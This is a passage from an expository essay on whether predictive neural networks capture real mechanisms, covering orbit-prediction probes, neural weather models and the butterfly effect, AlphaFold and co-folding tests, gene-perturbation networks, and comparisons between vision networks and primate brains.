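A description of a lone planet's elliptical orbit can contain everything needed to predict its motion. If the sun's mass is known, four numbers determine the future path of a planet moving in a plane, two for its position and two for its velocity. The ellipse description also uses four numbers: the lengths of the two axes, the direction the ellipse points and the planet's place on it. Anyone who knows which way round the planet travels can convert one set into the other. Engineers who track satellites often use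 the ellipse description.

The inductive bias probe would probably give a network of this kind a low score. Vafa and colleagues say their method does not depend on how a network represents the state, which is true for Othello, where the test depends only on whether two boards are the same. For orbits, however, they asked the network to learn weighted sums of the positions, velocities and masses. These sums are simple for a network that represents those quantities, but complicated for one that represents ellipses. A low score therefore can't distinguish a network without a world model from one with a different world model. Probing the later layers of the original network for ellipses could help, but Liu and colleagues examined only its coordinate tokens.

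Posner and colleagues recall an old example from the philosophy of science. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow or the reverse, but only the height explains the shadow. Kepler's laws and Newton's are related in a similar way. One can derive the force from the ellipse or the ellipse from the force, so predictions for an undisturbed planet can't show which of them a network relies on.

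Disturbing the planet would distinguish a network that fits ellipses from one that computes forces. Suppose a push makes the planet on the circular orbit 10 per cent faster. By Newton's law, it moves onto an ellipse that extends to 1.53 times the original radius and takes 42 per cent longer to complete. A network that fits one ellipse to its last hundred positions, nearly all of them from before the push, would probably keep predicting something close to the old circle. A network that computes the force from the last two positions would adjust to the new speed almost at once. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would cope better with unfamiliar conditions like these, but they did not test this.

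## Weather, proteins and the visual brain: networks as scientific predictors

Meteorologists have already run tests like the push on a planet on weather-forecasting networks. These networks compete directly with programs that solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, and anyone can check both kinds of forecast against the actual weather within days.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them over a few minutes. It uses rough formulas for clouds and gusts too small for the boxes to show. A neural weather model takes in the state of the whole atmosphere and outputs the state some hours later:

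next state = *N*(present state),

where *N* is the network. Feeding each output back in extends the forecast. Engineers usually fit *N* to about forty years of a record called ERA5, which combines observations with a physics-based model. The networks therefore learn from data that physical equations have already helped to shape.

Forecasters often score a prediction by how well its departures from the seasonal average correlate with the real ones, and call it skilful while the correlation stays above 0.6. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network Pangu-Weather is skilful by this measure for 9.3 days, and that the best networks beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this advantage holds for forecasts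 up to ten days ahead, and that a trained network can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model. The European forecasting centre, ECMWF, began running its own network alongside its physics-based model in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures.

Meteorologists once doubted that anyone could forecast the weather from data alone. The obvious method was to find the most similar day in the past and see what happened next. By one estimate cited by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, that method would need 10³⁰ years of records. The networks needed only forty years, so they must have learned something that applies to weather they have never seen.

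### Disturbing an average day

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, asked whether Pangu-Weather had learned how the atmosphere moves. They started from the average of many winters or summers, which is smoother than any real day. Left alone, the network would turn this average into some other weather, so they subtracted that change at every step:

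next state = *N*(present state) − [*N*(average) − average].

With this correction the average state stays constant, so any change is a response to a disturbance the researchers add. In a real atmosphere, a local disturbance takes time to affect distant places. In the network, too, the effects spread outwards at plausible speeds. Nothing in the network's design enforces this delay, and Hakim and Masanam had expected an immediate response all over the globe.

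In their hardest test, they lowered a pressure surface about 5.5 km above the North Pacific by 100 metres, which creates an area of low pressure, and left the wind and temperature unchanged. Air should start to flow towards the low. The Earth's rotation should then turn the flow to the right until it circles the low, as winds do on a weather map.

| Hours | Depth of the low | Added wind |
|---|---|---|
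| 0 | 100 m | none |
| 1 | 89 m | about 5 m/s, towards the low |
| 3 | 74 m | up to about 10 m/s, turning clockwise |
| 6 | 58 m | nearly parallel to the contours |

Real weather outside the tropics rarely contains a large low without matching winds, so the network could hardly have copied this sequence from its training data. In another experiment, weak low-pressure areas in the tropical Atlantic did not grow, but those deeper than about 5 hectopascals rapidly became hurricanes. A strong low died away when the researchers removed all the moisture from the air. This response is correct because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, and the network produced it even though completely dry air could not occur in a real summer.

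Hakim and Masanam also warmed part of the tropics by a tenth of a degree a day, which sent waves into both hemispheres, and added a disturbance to the winter jet stream, which produced storms and fronts. They conclude that the network encodes realistic physics. Their evidence is qualitative, since they compared the results with theory and earlier studies and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. Still, a system that only recognised familiar weather maps would have been unlikely to get all four tests right.

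### The missing butterfly

The same network fails a different test of disturbances. Small errors in a forecast grow, and the smallest eddies in the atmosphere change fastest. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather systems 5,000 km across to systems twice that size, and that each step at half the size takes 0.63 times as long. However tiny the original error, the whole journey takes at most

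5 + 3.2 + 2.0 + ... = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it means that better measurements eventually stop extending forecasts. If errors instead doubled every day and a half regardless of their size, making the initial error a thousand times smaller would extend the forecast by 15 days, and reducing it further would extend the forecast more.

Selz and Craig (2023) found in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* that errors in Pangu-Weather grew at a similar rate however small they were at the start, which wrongly implied that forecasts could be extended without limit. In a later paper, they write that tiny disturbances in physics-based simulations first grow where moist air is rising and condensing, and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

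An ordinary accuracy score doesn't reveal this failure. Errors in today's measurements of the atmosphere are so large that the butterfly effect hardly limits forecasts, and Pangu-Weather's response to errors of that size is mostly realistic. Its trouble with smaller errors may come from compressing the atmosphere into a much smaller internal description. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that the network strongly damps random disturbances in its first step, and suggests that this compression filters them out.

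Models newer than Pangu-Weather have not solved the problem. In *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested several networks, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, forecasts diverged quickly at first, but only because of numerical noise in the computation, so a test that measured only the speed of divergence would have wrongly passed them.

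Chen and colleagues examined four recent models designed to produce many possible forecasts at once: GenCast, AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM-ENS. They analysed 50 forecasts from each, all starting from the same day in June 2021. In all four models, the differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. At around 400 km, the evidence for this comes mostly from NeuralGCM-ENS, whose differences started more than ten times too small and stayed too small. In the other three, the differences at that scale were already near their maximum at the start, so their growth could not be tested.

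Chen and colleagues also examined how the wind's energy moves between motions of different sizes. In the atmosphere, energy tends to pass from smaller motions to larger ones. The three models fitted entirely to data had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not reproduce this transfer. NeuralGCM-ENS, which solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a network for the rest, reproduced it, although it had too little energy in medium-sized motions. A snapshot of the wind could therefore look right even in a model that transferred energy incorrectly.

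### Why less physics can mean better forecasts

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the networks forecast so well partly because they don't reproduce the butterfly effect. Training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, such as individual gusts. A network can learn their average effect on large weather systems without simulating them, and so avoids the errors that grow fastest.

They tested this idea on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather systems, and 256 fast ones. One network was given only the slow variables at widely spaced times. It predicted them well and had no butterfly effect. Another network of the same design was given every variable at every time step. Its errors grew explosively, much as they do in the true system, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

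They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Solving the physical equations in reverse fails almost at once, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, and reversing them magnifies every small error. A network trained on ERA5 nevertheless "predicted" the past skilfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. The past was consistently harder to predict than the future, and in the simplified atmosphere, networks trained on complete data lost the ability to run backwards. Both results count against the idea that the network had learned the weather as one learns a video, which plays equally well in either direction. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject that idea, partly because of disturbance tests like those of Hakim and Masanam.

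Pangu-Weather allows a comparison on real data because it has four separately trained networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The 24-hour network stays skilful for 9.3 days. The one-hour network shows fast early growth of small errors, something like a butterfly effect, but is skilful for only 2.0 days.

This comparison is harder to interpret than the one in the simplified atmosphere. The one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its errors have more chances to build up, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. It also generates more small-scale variation than its training data contain, and its errors don't necessarily grow fastest where it is raining, whereas those in physics-based models do. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are careful not to call its behaviour the real butterfly effect.

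Even so, this looks like another case of Shmueli's arithmetic, in which a model that left out a real effect predicted better than the true one. The disturbance tests are also compatible with the missing butterfly effect, because a network could have a good working model of storms, jet streams and hurricanes and a very poor one of the small motions underneath them. That would be a reasonable thing to learn for forecasting next week's weather, but it gives the wrong answer when used to estimate how far ahead anyone could ever forecast.

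### Storms outside the record

A hurricane stronger than any in the training data is a distribution shift. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested how a weather-forecasting network called FourCastNet handles such a shift by retraining it without any hurricanes of category 3 or above. It was about as accurate as before on ordinary weather, but it could not forecast category 5 hurricanes. A physics-based model doesn't depend on past hurricanes in this way, because its equations apply to strong winds as well as weak ones.

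The network did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin. It had some success with category 5 storms there, apparently because it had been trained on similar ones elsewhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this "translocation". It suggests that the network had learned something about strong storms that didn't depend on their location. But it couldn't extrapolate from weaker storms to very strong ones.

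The weakness extends beyond hurricanes. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models outperform neural ones on record-breaking extremes. A network can therefore score better on average but be less accurate during extreme weather, when forecasts matter most.

### Proteins and genes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In principle, physics determines the shape, because the chain tends to settle into one with low energy. AlphaFold, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids so well that two of its developers shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

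AlphaFold also compares the protein with related ones from other species, which gives it information that doesn't require physics. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change at one often has to be matched by a change at the other. With enough of these pairs, a program could work out the shape without any information about energy.

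In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tested whether AlphaFold had learned more than this. They withheld the related sequences and gave AlphaFold candidate shapes for a protein, some close to the real one and others badly wrong. AlphaFold's confidence in its output indicated well which candidates were accurate. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggest that AlphaFold has learned something like an energy function, and that the related sequences mainly provide a starting point in the search for the shape with the lowest energy.

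The score might measure energy, or it might measure how closely a shape resembles the natural proteins in the training data. Natural proteins have mostly settled into low-energy shapes, so the two measures would usually agree. To tell which one the score reflects, researchers have to construct a case where the two differ.

Matthew Masters and colleagues did this in 2025 for a related task, predicting where a small molecule attaches to a protein. They tested AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models, which predict the protein and the molecule together. In one test, they used an enzyme with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Working on a computer, they replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with ones that could no longer hold ATP. In one version, the replacements were bulky enough to fill the pocket. The models often still placed ATP there, sometimes with overlapping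 atoms.

This is strong evidence that the models relied on having seen ATP in similar enzymes. It doesn't refute Roney and Ovchinnikov's earlier result, because they studied an older network and tested only how it judged the shape of a protein on its own. A network could model how a chain folds well enough to be useful but model poorly what holds a small molecule in place. This failure would still be a problem for drug designers, who often want predictions about molecules and pockets unlike any in the database.

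Researchers have also looked inside ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences. Posner and colleagues describe studies that found features in it corresponding to binding sites and common structural patterns. The same tools have given less encouraging results for networks trained on gene activity in single cells. In two of these, Geneformer and scGPT, attention patterns (which show what the network draws on for each prediction) reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which.

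One gene's activity can be used to predict another's even if neither affects the other, as with the dancing and the rain in the village. This matters when biologists want to know what will happen if they switch a gene on or off. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared several large networks on this task with deliberately simple methods. For pairs of genes, the simple method added the effects of changing each gene alone. If changing gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and changing gene B lowers it by 0.5, the forecast for changing both is a rise of 1.5. None of the networks predicted better than this method, even though it wrongly assumes that genes never interact.

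Dawes's equal weights had beaten trained judges in the same way. But we can learn more about the networks from the simple method's success in this case, because they were supposed to have learned from millions of cells how genes regulate one another, and that knowledge should have given them an advantage in predicting interactions between genes.

### The visual brain in both directions

Researchers who study weather and proteins ask whether a network has captured the laws behind its data, while those who study vision ask whether it works in the same way as a primate's brain. Vision researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and an artificial network, fit a weighted sum of the network's features to each recorded neuron's response, and check the fit on new pictures. A researcher quoted in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recalls that such networks were the first models able to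 predict neural responses.

A network can pass this test while doing much that the brain does not. If a network has 100 independent features and ten of them match what the neurons respond to, the fitted sum can give the other ninety a weight of zero and predict the neurons perfectly. In the reverse test, which predicts the features from the neurons, the neurons account completely for ten features and not at all for the other ninety, an average of 10 per cent. The reverse test therefore shows how much of the network has a counterpart in the brain, whereas the usual test shows only whether the brain's signals are somewhere in the network.

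Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested the reverse, whether neurons can predict the networks' features, in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. They used 1,320 natural or realistic images of things such as bears, chairs and faces, and another 300 that showed the same objects in forms such as drawings and outlines. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' features as well. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) and SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* both describe the study.

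The researchers could record only a small sample of neurons, but that alone does not produce the imbalance, which did not appear when they compared the neurons of one animal with those of another. Some of the unmatched features might still have counterparts in parts of the brain that nobody recorded. The matched features were better than the unmatched ones at predicting how people behave, which suggests that the test detects a real difference between them.

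Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) show in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that the imbalance can change. They trained image networks without brain data, adding a penalty that concentrated the variation in the network's activity into fewer dimensions. The share of the features' variation that monkey neurons could predict rose from 12 to 29 per cent.

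This doesn't necessarily make the network more like a brain. If every feature in a network tracked the brightness of the picture, a few neurons sensitive to brightness could predict them all, and the reverse score would be excellent. Concentrating the activity into fewer dimensions brings a network somewhat closer to that case. This should lower the forward score, and it did. Kostousov and colleagues call the loss modest, but their combined score for the two directions implies that the forward score fell from about 60 per cent to about 33. A convincing model of the brain would have to do well in both directions.

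It is harder to judge how well a model matches a brain, because no two brains are identical. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should differ from a brain no more than one animal's brain differs from another's, in both behaviour and internal activity. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) builds its method on similar comparisons between animals, and finds that a model can be both good at predicting neurons and mechanistically accurate.

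Better performance alone doesn't seem to bring networks closer to this standard. For some years, networks that recognised objects better also matched primate vision better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found on three benchmarks that this trend has levelled off, and in some cases reversed, as networks reach or exceed human accuracy. A network that already recognises objects better than a monkey does is unlikely to become more like a monkey with every further improvement.

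### Interpreting the model or the world

Scientists disagree about whether examining the inside of a network that predicts well can teach them about what it predicts. Posner and colleagues argue that this kind of research interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". If a network never learned the real mechanism, examining it cannot reveal that mechanism. They want researchers to build networks out of reusable mechanisms instead of searching for mechanisms after training.

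The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* adds that a mechanism might be in the network and still be no use to a person. In the 1950s Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical pulse of a nerve cell with four variables, few enough for a scientist to reason with. The essay complains that AlphaFold offers nothing comparable, and that neuroscientists who model a brain with a huge network may end up with two things they don't understand. (It also repeats the story about astronomers stacking up epicycles, which Gingerich calls a myth.)

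Serre and Pavlick (2025) share much of this caution in *From Prediction to Understanding*. One of their examples is Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than established psychological theories did. But critics found that it could sometimes do well without being told what the task was, by relying on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. No person could do the task that way, so in those cases its accuracy was not evidence of how people decide.

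Serre and Pavlick still think a network can be useful to science even if its mechanisms differ from the brain's, because it can suggest what to look for in the brain. Researchers have found directions in the activity of language models that correspond to relations between words. Adding one such direction while the model is processing "good" makes it produce "bad", and adding another makes it produce "bueno". Perhaps the brain stores relations between ideas in a similar way. If so, the difference between the brain's responses to "good" and "bad" should resemble the difference for other pairs of opposites, which neuroscientists can check with a brain scanner.

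An accurate network may also help researchers build a simpler one. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reports that researchers trained large networks to predict how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to pictures, then developed a much smaller model that made it clearer how the neurons process an image.

Posner and colleagues are right that a feature found in a network is a fact about the network. It becomes evidence about brains, proteins or storms only when someone tests it on them. Breiman's importance scores had the same limit. But scientists have long taken hypotheses from unreliable sources, and a network that predicts well seems a better source than most.
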